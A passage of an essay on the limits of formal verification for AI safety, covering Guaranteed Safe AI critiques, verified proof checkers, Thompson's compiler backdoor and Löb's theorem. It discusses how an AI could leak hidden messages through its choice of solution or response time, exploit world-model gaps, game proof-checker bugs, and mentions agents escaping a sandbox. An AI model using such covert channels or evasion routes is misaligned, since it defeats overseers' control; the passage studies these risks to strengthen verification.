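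Smith argued that before people write a program, they form a model of its subject. For a program that gives drugs to patients, they would model the patient, the drug and the rate at which the body absorbs it. The model has to leave out almost everything else, because nobody could compute with a complete description of a patient. But the program acts on the actual patient. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification, and people write the specification in terms of the same model. If the model for a missile-warning radar leaves out the moon, the program can meet its specification and still raise a false alarm when the moon rises. Smith thought that such a proof shows only that two descriptions are consistent, and that nobody had a general theory of how models relate to the world.

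Researchers in formal methods, the field that develops mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, mostly accept this point but reply that it applies to every way of building software. A tester who has not thought of the moon will not test for it either, and critics can at least examine an explicit model.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete. A reader of the model has to think of the moon to notice that it is missing, whereas the radar's operators discovered the problem by switching the system on. Unlike reading a formal model, tests and trial runs expose a system to things its designers forgot.

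### Programs on physical machines

"Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)" (1986), a post to a forum about computer risks, quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare as calling proof "technically, a completely reliable method of ensuring the correctness of programs". In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer denied that such a method was possible even in theory.

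Fetzer thought that "program" could mean either a text that defines steps for an abstract machine or something that causes a physical machine to behave in a certain way. We can prove theorems about the abstract machine, as we can about triangles, because definitions determine what it does. But we need observation to learn what a chip does when its voltage changes. Any conclusion about a running computer therefore needs the premise that the computer behaves like the abstract machine, and we cannot prove that premise.

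Ten researchers protested to the journal about the article, and many in the field felt that Fetzer had refuted something that no serious person believed. Hoare himself had written in 1969 that proofs would let people predict a program's behaviour "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Avra Cohn, who worked on verifying a British microprocessor called Viper, said, much as Fetzer did, that neither a designer's intention nor a physical chip can be proved correct.

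Others responded to Fetzer by extending the proofs down towards the hardware. In the late 1980s, a Texas company called Computational Logic verified a small compiler, an assembler and the design of a processor, and linked the proofs together. This reduced Fetzer's premise to the claim that the circuits work as described. That premise always remains, but it is modest as long as nobody tampers with the circuits, because engineers can measure how often they fail.

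### Dickson's five limitations and Omohundro's answers

Writers on AI safety took up the argument after Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper and the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) identifies two critiques as the most substantive. One is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which lists five limitations. Omohundro replied to it at length in the comments.

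Proofs concern symbols, not physical systems. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the descent or a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

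Omohundro replied that the world's bridges, about five million of them, rarely fall down because engineers have design rules and know when those rules apply. A proof could confirm that an AI system's bridge design obeys every rule, so nobody would have to trust the designer. Another commenter objected that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could follow them all and exploit whatever they leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary and said that it needs a much higher standard. The concession is significant because powerful adversaries are his main reason for demanding proofs.

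**The worst threats are too complex to model.** Dickson argues that we would have to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because no one can know in advance where people will post a chatbot's answer or who will read it.

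Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never proposed to calculate which DNA is dangerous. They wanted synthesis machines to refuse any sequence without a cryptographic signature from an official body that had judged it safe. The proof would then cover the machine's signature check, and human experts would judge the biology. This is far more feasible, and it leaves human judgement where Dickson says it has to be. Dickson's misreading was easy to make, though, because the 2023 paper described AI that would not synthesise designs unless they were "provably safe for humans".

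Even a perfect model of the body needs data about a particular body's starting conditions, which nobody can measure. Dickson notes that scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Omohundro pointed out that simulation is only one way to prove something about a system. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys $m\ddot{x} = -kx$, where $x$ is the distance from rest, $m$ the mass and $k$ the stiffness. The total energy

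$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so $|x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$ at all times. If we know only that the energy is at most 1 joule and the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, we can conclude that the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from rest, without knowing where it started. The toy car's invariant works in the same way. A commenter doubted that anything so neat exists for neural networks. Omohundro granted that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said that people could impose constraints on them and prove that they stay within those constraints.

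**AI will help too late.** Dickson accepts that AI will be good at finding proofs. He doubts that it will soon be good at modelling and specification, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts, and waiting for a superintelligence would defeat the purpose. Omohundro called this the biggest of the five challenges. In 2024 he passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and the ten open problems that OpenAI announced in August 2026 suggest that the forecast was, if anything, cautious. But Dickson had already conceded that AI would be good at proofs, and success with open problems in mathematics is weak evidence that it will be good at modelling.

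**A proof may describe a different machine from the one in use.** A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser cannot easily tell whether it describes the synthesiser on her bench. Checking is even harder for someone using a chatbot over the internet. Dickson concludes that proofs would have to come with continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, and agrees that people would then have to trust the hardware too. Fetzer's premise is therefore still needed, and here someone may be deliberately trying to make it false.

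A commenter who likes proof-carrying code pointed out that a proof that a program resists attack concerns that program, but a proof that it will never harm anything else requires a description of everything else, including the unknown bug in some old database server that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox through a server that the people who validated it had thought they understood.

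### Hatfield-Dodds on what modelling biology would take

The other critique is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that many papers in the field claim too much, but he is not hostile to it. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool used by about a million developers that searches for inputs that make programs break their stated properties.

He separates four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. Errors can enter between any two levels, and a proof usually connects only the specification and the implementation. He also thinks the weights of a large neural network are intractable to reason about, even in one with only a few billion.

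He objects to the Guaranteed Safe AI design because "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Instead of convincing him that the system is safe, a developer now has to convince him that the world model is accurate enough and the verification sound. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing about each item directly.

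Hatfield-Dodds's main example is biology. He took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a machine that proves its DNA is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that around 40% of the RNA in people is unidentified. Researchers had recently found some in the gut that folds into a regular shape, and they have little idea what it does. The calculations would also need quantum chemistry on a scale far beyond what is possible today. Dickson's numbers make the problem look like a shortage of computing power and data, which might ease. Hatfield-Dodds describes a shortage of knowledge, which more computing power wouldn't fix because we can't model a molecule that nobody has noticed.

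Omohundro's point about signatures answers this objection for synthesis machines, but not for new DNA sequences, where the experts themselves would like a proof.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he does not accept it as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. Conventional code will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using both. Restricting AI to being a tool would not last either, because someone will turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and sending its answers to a robot.

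### What Ammann accepts and what she disputes

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, and she largely agrees that the weights of large networks are intractable. She thinks Guaranteed Safe AI is unsuitable for chatbots, chaotic systems and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it where the science is solid, such as for running electrical grids and supply chains, and sees it as a way to contain a powerful AI system and get useful work out of it without first aligning its goals with ours.

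She thinks the critics have misread the proposal in a few places. Nobody needs to prove anything about a large network's weights, because the proofs concern what its outputs would do in the world model. The critics overlook proven limits on the probability of harm when they contrast 100% certainty with rough estimates. She also denies that a model needs complete data about starting conditions.

The last of these depends on what she calls sound overapproximation. If the model allows everything that could really happen, and everything it allows is safe, then everything that could really happen is safe. The model may be extremely vague as long as it leaves nothing out. A model consisting only of the claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague but can still be true.

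The toy car could use a model of this kind. The original model set braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared and failed on a wet road. If we assume only that the brakes provide *at least* 2, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second is at most 100 metres. The controller keeps a gap of 102 metres, and the proof covers the wet road, where the car needs 80. It still doesn't cover ice. We could assume even weaker brakes, but the gap would grow until no one could use the car in traffic. Hatfield-Dodds said in the comments on Ammann's post that he does not believe anyone can build sound models of complicated systems that are also tight enough to be useful.

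Probabilities can be vague in the same way. If a model gives the chance of rain only as a range from 10% to 40%, and rain makes an accident more likely, the proof has to use 40%.

Ammann applies the idea to viruses. She argues that we can show a virus will not infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. This means modelling a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. If no pair of proteins lets the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is beyond current capabilities.

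This is a clever way to shrink the problem, but it is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and there is no other way into a cell, and both are claims about biology. Infection is also only one kind of harm. Dickson had mentioned DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells by gene editing, which would not need a viral protein to enter them.

In case the model is wrong, Ammann adds a runtime monitor, a program that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a cautious backup when they diverge. In one design, the system checks before each step that the backup could still recover afterwards, so the proof needs to look only a couple of steps ahead. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the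 monitor tests whether it is. The monitor helps only if it detects an error early enough. If the car brakes gently at a junction and slows less than predicted, the monitor can widen the gap, but if the first hard braking of the day is an emergency, it will detect the error too late.

Ammann's defence against hidden messages shows how careful thought can still miss something. An AI system might pass information to an accomplice through its choice among several valid solutions. Ammann would therefore require a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system could convey only one bit, by answering or declining to answer. A commenter noticed that the system could also vary how long it takes to answer. The uniqueness proof would still be valid, but the model it relies on leaves out response time.

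Hatfield-Dodds was at the workshop where the Guaranteed Safe AI paper took shape and turned down an offer to be a co-author. He is frustrated that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they defend the approach as feasible, but about general AI when they explain why it matters. Ammann replies in part that securing power grids and software would limit what a rogue AI could do. This is a good reason to fund the work, but the guarantee still would not cover a system that talks to millions of people.

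### One in a million, and 99 per cent

Suppose that a proof limits the chance of serious harm to one in a million according to the world model, and that experts are 99% confident that the model is adequate, meaning that the real risk is no higher than the model's. If the model is inadequate, the proof tells us nothing, so we have to allow for the worst case, in which harm is certain. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; 0.99 \times 0.000001 \;+\; 0.01 \times 1 \;\approx\; 0.01.$$

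The overall bound is about 1%, ten thousand times higher than the number in the certificate. Changing each input in turn shows where the effort should go:

| Bound inside the model | Confidence in the model | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 0.0002% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely changes the overall bound, while reducing doubt about the model tenfold makes that bound nearly ten times smaller. To bring the overall bound near one in a million, the experts would have to reduce their doubt about the model to about the level of the proof's own bound.

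The 1% is an upper limit and may be far too high, because most inadequate models are probably wrong in ways that hurt nobody. If only one in a hundred of them would lead to harm, the bound falls to about 0.01%, but that one-in-a-hundred figure is also a judgement from outside the proof.

A world model deserves less confidence when an adversary can exploit its errors. Experts might be 99% sure of a braking model because it has worked on nearly every road they tried, but a capable AI system that gains from breaking the rules will look for the roads where the model fails. Success under ordinary conditions is then weak evidence that the model will hold under the conditions the system chooses.

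The proof still has value. Testing would also require an assumption that the test conditions resemble real ones. Even if they do, it would take about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million.

### Whether this judgement is intuition

If the 99% is a hunch, the certificate depends on the intuition it was supposed to replace. But the figure could instead come from a track record. Suppose that engineers had put 500 braking models into service, all built by the same methods, and that five had proved inadequate. Then "99%" would summarize that record, and an outsider could check it. De Millo and colleagues similarly said that we trust the equations engineers use to calculate stress because we see bridges that stand.

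People can also test a model one assumption at a time. When researchers verified parts of ACAS X, an American system that warns pilots of collisions, they assumed that aircraft respond correctly to its instructions. An investigator can compare that assumption with flight records and correct it if pilots respond slowly. Like other science, this testing uses expertise and can be wrong, but nobody has to accept its results on someone's intuition.

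Missing items are harder to test for than wrong numbers. An engineer who doubts the figure for the brakes knows what to measure, but nobody at the radar station had thought to include the moon. Trial runs, incident reports and rewards for outsiders who break the model can uncover omissions one by one, but they give only a rough idea of how many are left. For an AI system unlike any before it, there is also no record of 500 similar models, so a figure of 99% would mostly express how confident some experts feel. Even when the experts are good, that is close to what critics of informal safety arguments mean by intuition.

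People can also correct their judgements about the specification, though in a different way. They can examine surprising cases that satisfy it and decide whether those cases are acceptable, and Ammann hopes that AI tools will generate such cases. Measurement cannot determine how much risk they should accept.

Correction also requires a failure that people can learn from. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State met the design standards of its day, but it collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened. The collapse killed a dog but no people, and engineers then learned to test their designs in wind tunnels. Experts who model a far more capable AI system may not get a first failure that does so little harm, and until they do, they will be estimating the chance that they have left something out.

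## Whether a proof checker can be proved correct

A proof checker is a program, so one way to settle doubts about it is to prove it correct. "Correct" can mean that the program follows its stated rules, so that any file it accepts contains a derivation under those rules, or that the rules prove only truths. A checker could be correct in the first sense but not the second. For example, it could correctly apply the two rules for tonk, which together let any statement be derived from any other, and still certify an unsafe reactor as safe.

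Proving the first claim is ordinary program verification, and the simple specification that Arkoudas and Bringsjord pointed to makes it easier. Proving the second claim is subject to a limit that Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931.

### Gödel's second theorem

Take a formal theory T whose axioms a program can list and which includes a modest amount of arithmetic. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. T can then express the claim that no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1. Logicians write this claim as Con(T), because a theory of this kind contradicts itself exactly when it proves 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is:

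$$\text{If } T \text{ is consistent, then } T \text{ does not prove } \mathrm{Con}(T).$$

(This assumes that Con(T) describes T's proofs in the standard way. Some contrived definitions of "proof" escape the theorem by building consistency in.)

If T's rules prove only truths, they never prove 0 = 1. So a proof in T that T's rules are sound would yield a proof in T that T is consistent, and T can prove that only if it is inconsistent. Such a proof would be worthless, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.

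The theorem still allows T to prove that a certain program follows T's rules, because that is a fact about the program. T may also prove that weaker theories are consistent, and a stronger theory may prove that T is consistent. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But a proof that assumes all of ZFC would hardly reassure anyone who doubted arithmetic.

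### HOL Light and Milawa

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, addressed both claims in his 2006 paper *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light*. He described HOL Light's logic within HOL Light itself, interpreted its formulas as statements about sets, and showed that each rule derives only true statements from true statements. Because of Gödel's theorem, he could not do this for the full logic using only that logic, so he proved two related results. In unmodified HOL Light, he proved that the logic is consistent without its axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite collection exists. He then added an axiom asserting that a much larger infinite collection exists, and proved that the full logic is consistent.

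Harrison also verified a detailed model of the kernel's code, which is about 400 lines of OCaml. The model left out the part of the kernel that lets users introduce definitions. The proof also did not account for the fact that OCaml programs could, at that time, alter text in place. A malicious script could therefore rename a constant after the kernel had accepted a theorem about it.

Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas, starts with a simple checker for a logic of recursive functions. Proofs made only of elementary steps get very long, so Davis wrote a series of more capable checkers that accept bigger steps. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof that every theorem the new one accepts also has a proof in elementary steps.

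Davis and Magnus Myreen later verified Milawa using a different proof assistant, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 2,000-line kernel, written in Lisp, follows that logic. They combined this with Myreen's verification of a program that runs Lisp on x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers. Their final theorem, published in 2015, is that Milawa prints only true statements when it runs on this verified Lisp. The theorem covers the machine code as well as the source, but it depends on HOL4 and on a mathematical description of how an x86 processor behaves.

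### Candle and the CakeML compiler

Milawa's logic is too limited for much of modern mathematics. Candle (2022), by Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, brings the same kind of guarantee to a version of HOL Light, this time with definitions included. The theorem, again proved in HOL4, is that every fact the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. This holds whatever commands the user types, so a script cannot forge a theorem.

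Candle depends on CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, which Ramana Kumar, Myreen and colleagues published in 2014. A compiler translates human-written source code into the machine code that a processor runs. CakeML comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code requires, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

Candle's proof assumes that a collection of sets large enough to interpret higher-order logic exists, which higher-order logic alone cannot prove. It also assumes that the processor and operating system behave as their models describe. Someone who accepts those assumptions still has to trust HOL4, whose kernel runs on a compiler that nobody has verified. But HOL4 only had to work correctly while the proof was made, not each time someone uses Candle, and other checkers can recheck the proof.

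### MetaCoq and what Coq cannot prove about itself

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use type theory, in which every expression has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement, often simplifying both first.

*Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, presents a type checker written in Coq and a proof, also in Coq, that the checker follows a formal description of Coq's rules. The project is called MetaCoq, now MetaRocq. The proof assumes that simplifying an expression always finishes. This assumption implies that Coq is consistent, because any proof of a falsehood could then be fully simplified, and no fully simplified expression can be a proof of a falsehood. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent Coq cannot prove its own consistency, so Sozeau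 and colleagues had to assume that simplification always finishes.

MetaRocq's developers described the result as a move from trusted code to trusted theory, which seems right. People no longer have to assume that thousands of lines of intricate code are correct, but they still have to make an assumption about the rules. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that MetaRocq also takes for granted the component that decides which recursive definitions are acceptable, and that this component has caused soundness bugs in the past. MetaRocq cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks some features that the library uses.

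### Lean4Lean in late 2026

Mario Carneiro worked in the opposite order for Lean. He first wrote a checker, Lean4Lean, that could handle everything the official kernel handles, and then began to verify it. Lean4Lean is written in Lean and closely follows the official C++ kernel. It checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

The verified part consists of four central functions. One works out types, another decides whether two expressions are equal under Lean's rules, and two simplify expressions. Carneiro proved that when these functions return an answer, it is right according to a formal description of the rules. He did not have to prove that they always finish. Simplification in Lean sometimes runs forever, so the checker gives up after 1,000 nested calls of a certain kind. This limit can make it reject a valid proof but cannot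 make it accept a false one.

These results apply to a fixed environment, meaning an existing library of definitions and theorems. The proof does not yet cover adding a new item to the library, which a kernel must do to be usable. There is also no proof about inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, every natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number.

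Nested inductive types are more awkward. For example, we can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached, so the definition of "tree" refers to lists of trees. The kernel expands such a definition into a simpler one, checks that, and translates back. Lean4Lean contains working code for all of this, but Carneiro calls the missing theory of inductive types the largest remaining piece of theoretical work.

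In July 2026, Kumar, who helped create CakeML and Candle, found that the way Lean's official kernel handled nested inductive types let a malicious program prove anything, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in its release notes. Lean4Lean's verified functions would not have protected against an error in that part of the code.

The proof's foundations are weaker in two respects than its list of verified functions suggests. First, the verification needs each expression's type to be unique, up to Lean's notion of equality. Carneiro proved this on paper in his 2019 thesis, but found an error in a technical lemma when he tried to formalise the argument. He still believes the claim and now lists it as a conjecture. Second, although the thesis also has arguments for the soundness of Lean's rules that do not depend on this claim, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), POPL's notice for a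 conference talk that January, states that "the proof of soundness has not been formalized".

The other weakness is that the verification makes an assumption that Lean can disprove. Carneiro discovered a soundness bug in the official kernel when he could not prove a lemma about a counting function. The function stored its result in 20 bits and failed on enormous expressions. The Lean developers stopped the exploit by making the program crash in such cases, but they left the function's definition visible. Lean can therefore still prove that the function's result never exceeds a certain size, while the verification assumes that the function is right for every expression. These claims contradict each other for huge expressions, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. For now, readers must trust, without proof, that no part of the verification exploits this one. I think that trust is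 reasonable, because the real program never gets as far as those expressions.

The effort has still been worthwhile, since it uncovered a bug that tests had missed. Lean4Lean also does well as a program. On Lean's public test page for alternative checkers, it rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts 143 of the 150 valid ones.

### Why reading the source code is not enough

A regulator who has read every line of a kernel, and even proved those lines correct, will run something else, the machine code that a compiler produced from them. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how much can go wrong here in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His target was the program that checks passwords when people log in. It works like this:

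1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. He adds a second change. When the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this source code and installs the resulting compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, and anyone may inspect it. But people have to compile it with the installed compiler, which puts the two changes back each time, so the secret password still works in every new version.

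A proof checker would be as good a target as a login program. The altered compiler could make the checker accept any file that contains a certain string of symbols. The compiled kernel would then accept false theorems, even though a proof about its source code would still hold.

CakeML's developers dealt with part of this problem by running the compiler inside HOL4. They treated the compiler as a mathematical function, applied it to its own source code, and had HOL4 prove which bytes it outputs. A theorem states that those bytes behave as the compiler should, and no ordinary compiler produced them. Thompson's trick could still affect the compiler on which HOL4 runs, but the attacker would have had to foresee this proof and tamper with it convincingly.

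### What a second implementation adds

David Wheeler worked out a more general defence in the 2000s. Suppose we suspect compiler A and have its source code. We compile that source with an unrelated compiler B. The result should behave like A, although its bytes will differ because B made it. We then use this result to compile A's source again. If A contains no hidden change and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the new copy should match the original A byte for byte. A hidden change in A would show up as a difference, unless B contains the same change.

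Wheeler's method works even if B is not completely trusted, as long as whoever tampered with A did not also tamper with B in a matching way. Independent proof checkers, which de Bruijn's design allows, give a similar benefit. Lean's release notes list kernel bugs that would have affected people who relied on the official kernel alone, but not those who also used an external checker such as nanoda, which is written in Rust.

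Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates would be a mistake, because their errors may be related. If each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million and their errors were unrelated, both would accept about one bad proof in a trillion. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that errors are unrelated by having 27 programmers write the same program separately and running each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

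Different proof checkers can also share bugs. Lean's developers describe a bug that led both the official kernel and nanoda to accept the same bogus proof, though they believed Lean4Lean did not have it. Lean4Lean follows the official kernel's code so closely that the test page calls it "not really an independent implementation". An adversary can instead exploit a different bug in each checker. In July, nanoda did not have the error that Kumar found, so he wrote a single proof that exploited both that error and a separate bug in nanoda.

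A second checker therefore makes an attack harder by an amount that nobody can calculate, and it is no help against unsound rules.

### Processors and physics

The machine code runs on a processor. In 2019, Andreas Lööw and colleagues, working with the CakeML team, published a proof connecting CakeML to Silver, a small processor they had designed. For a program compiled for Silver, the chain of proofs runs from the source code down to a description of the circuit in Verilog, a language hardware engineers use. Software then has to turn that description into a physical circuit, and the circuit has to behave as digital circuits are supposed to.

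Real circuits sometimes make errors, and an attacker can exploit them. In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel attacked Java, a language whose type system is meant to stop untrusted programs from accessing memory that isn't theirs. Their program filled the memory with carefully arranged data and waited for an error, which they made more likely by heating the memory chips with a lamp. When a single bit changed, the program had about a 70% chance of taking control. LCF-style proof assistants rely on a type system to prevent forged theorems, so a hostile proof script could try a similar attack.

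Nobody can prove that a chip will stay cool, but engineers can measure how often bits change, use memory that detects such errors, and repeat the check on several machines. Repetition works very well against random faults because stray radiation is unlikely to change the same bit twice. It works less well against someone who can choose the file and access the hardware, so the regulator should run the check on machines that the developer has never touched and cannot control.

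### Löb's theorem and a system that trusts its successor

So far, people have decided which checker to trust. A self-improving AI system would have to make such decisions itself. A cautious designer might let the system replace itself only if it can prove that the replacement is safe. If the replacement reasons in the same theory, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to that proof.

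For a theory T like those in Gödel's theorem, write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

T can prove the claim "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove, even though the claim looks harmless.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a short proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ is false and therefore that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

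In a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to an agent whose rule is to take an action only if T proves that the action will achieve the agent's goal. The agent is considering whether to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule.

The agent can reason that the successor will act only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. To conclude that the action *will* achieve the goal, the agent must infer "this is true" from "T proves this" for whatever the successor may later prove. By Löb's theorem, T allows this inference only for statements that T already proves, and the agent does not know in advance which actions the successor will consider. So it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

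We could give the agent a stronger theory, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only a system with a still weaker theory, and after enough generations little of the theory is left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe constructions that avoid this decline, but say that these only partly resolve the puzzle.

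Kang and Kim's observation about safety theorems weakens the missing assumption. If the successor only has to prove that no run ever leads to a violation, the parent only has to assume that T is consistent, not that everything T proves is true. But T cannot prove its own consistency either.

Milawa shows one practical way around the problem. Its checkers do replace themselves, each time using a proof that the new checker accepts only what the elementary checker could in principle accept. Löb's theorem does not apply because the proof compares two checkers and does not mention truth. Milawa is programmed to accept a statement once it has established that an elementary proof exists, much as a programmer can build modus ponens into a machine without writing the rule down as a premise. Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that this step is sound.

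Another way around this problem is to have the old checker keep checking the successor's proofs, as in proof-carrying code and Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme. Nobody then has to trust in advance whatever the successor might prove. However, the successor can never replace the old checker, and must wait for it to check a proof before each action that needs one.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

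A recent theorem uses related reasoning to reach what sounds like a much broader conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider a system that answers questions or says "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof, a record of tests or no good reason at all.
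- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

One theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. Its simplest version concerns whether programs halt on every input.

Let A be the system. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes a program P and a record of A's execution. G checks that the record is genuine and ends with A outputting that P always halts. If so, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's answer. Otherwise, G halts immediately.

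If A is accurate, G always halts, because it only runs programs that A has correctly declared to halt. Suppose A declared that G always halts, and G were given a copy of itself and the record of that declaration. G would have to run itself on those inputs and return an answer different from its own, which is impossible. So A never declares that G always halts, but people who trust A can prove in a few lines that it does.

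This result holds however long A runs and however A works, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it. One version covers programs that enter "harmful" states, provided that A always halts and does not enter such states itself. In another, a short proof shows that a certain program does not halt within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. A third version lets A give probabilities that are only right to within 0.25. If A always halts, there is still a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 on which A always abstains.

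People can give a short proof that G halts because they have an extra premise, that A is accurate. If A used that premise to declare that G halts, G would call itself forever on some inputs, and the premise would be false. But an ordinary proof checker would accept the proof if somebody gave it the premise as an axiom, so the result does not show that people have an insight that machines lack. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew a conclusion of that kind from Gödel's work, but Panigrahy and Sharan say that their own aim is different.

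The result applies to few practical cases, because G is a program about A, and a developer who wants a certificate for a braking controller has no reason to include anything like it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that theirs is a worst-case result, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, a little speculatively, that general-purpose systems may be asked about programs that call those systems. Developers could train a new version of A to handle G, but there would be a similar program that the new version could not handle.

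The theorem rules out a verifier that is never wrong, that everyone knows is never wrong, and that can settle whatever people can settle. A regulator doesn't need all three properties, because her verifier only has to reject bad proofs.

### Where the chain ends

Proof can replace nearly all of the trust that people once placed in programmers to make a program follow its rules. Candle and Milawa show that this is possible down to machine code, and Silver extends the proof to a circuit design. The remaining premise, about physical machines, is the one Fetzer said nobody could prove, and it is tested instead. The tests cover bits and voltages, which engineers understand well, and don't involve the AI system that the certificate describes.

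Any proof that a checker's rules prove only truths relies on stronger axioms, so trust in the rules ultimately rests on a judgement about axioms. Carneiro argued in his thesis that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals" added, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Mathematicians have worked with such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction. That is good evidence that the assumptions are consistent, but not a proof, which would need further axioms.

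How much people must accept on judgement depends on the logic they choose. The digital car's certificate needs a finite calculation and a little induction, so a checker for such certificates could use a theory weak enough to be proved consistent in ZFC, or even in ordinary arithmetic. Most people who write proofs in Lean accept far stronger assumptions for convenience. A regulator worried about the rules could require certificates in the weaker theory, but the proofs would be longer and take more work to write.

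## Errors found in proof checkers in 2026

Most people who use proof assistants rely on kernels that programmers have carefully written and tested but nobody has proved correct. In 2026, AI systems became good enough to search these kernels for mistakes. Regulators should care more about such searches than about accidental errors, because the searches resemble what an AI system might do to get a bad certificate accepted.

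People usually demonstrate a soundness bug by getting the checker to accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition. Anyone with such a proof can derive any statement from it, as they could with the rules for tonk.

### The record before 2026

Sozeau and colleagues, who built the verified checker for Coq (now Rocq), wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. They explained that much of the kernel's code relies on unstated assumptions, which later changes can easily break. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly because of this record. They seemed to have succeeded at first, as nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. People have since reported such bugs in Lean 4, and Carneiro's 20-bit counting function was an early example.

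Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Paulson, one of its creators, acknowledges them in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic and adds that for all he knows "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

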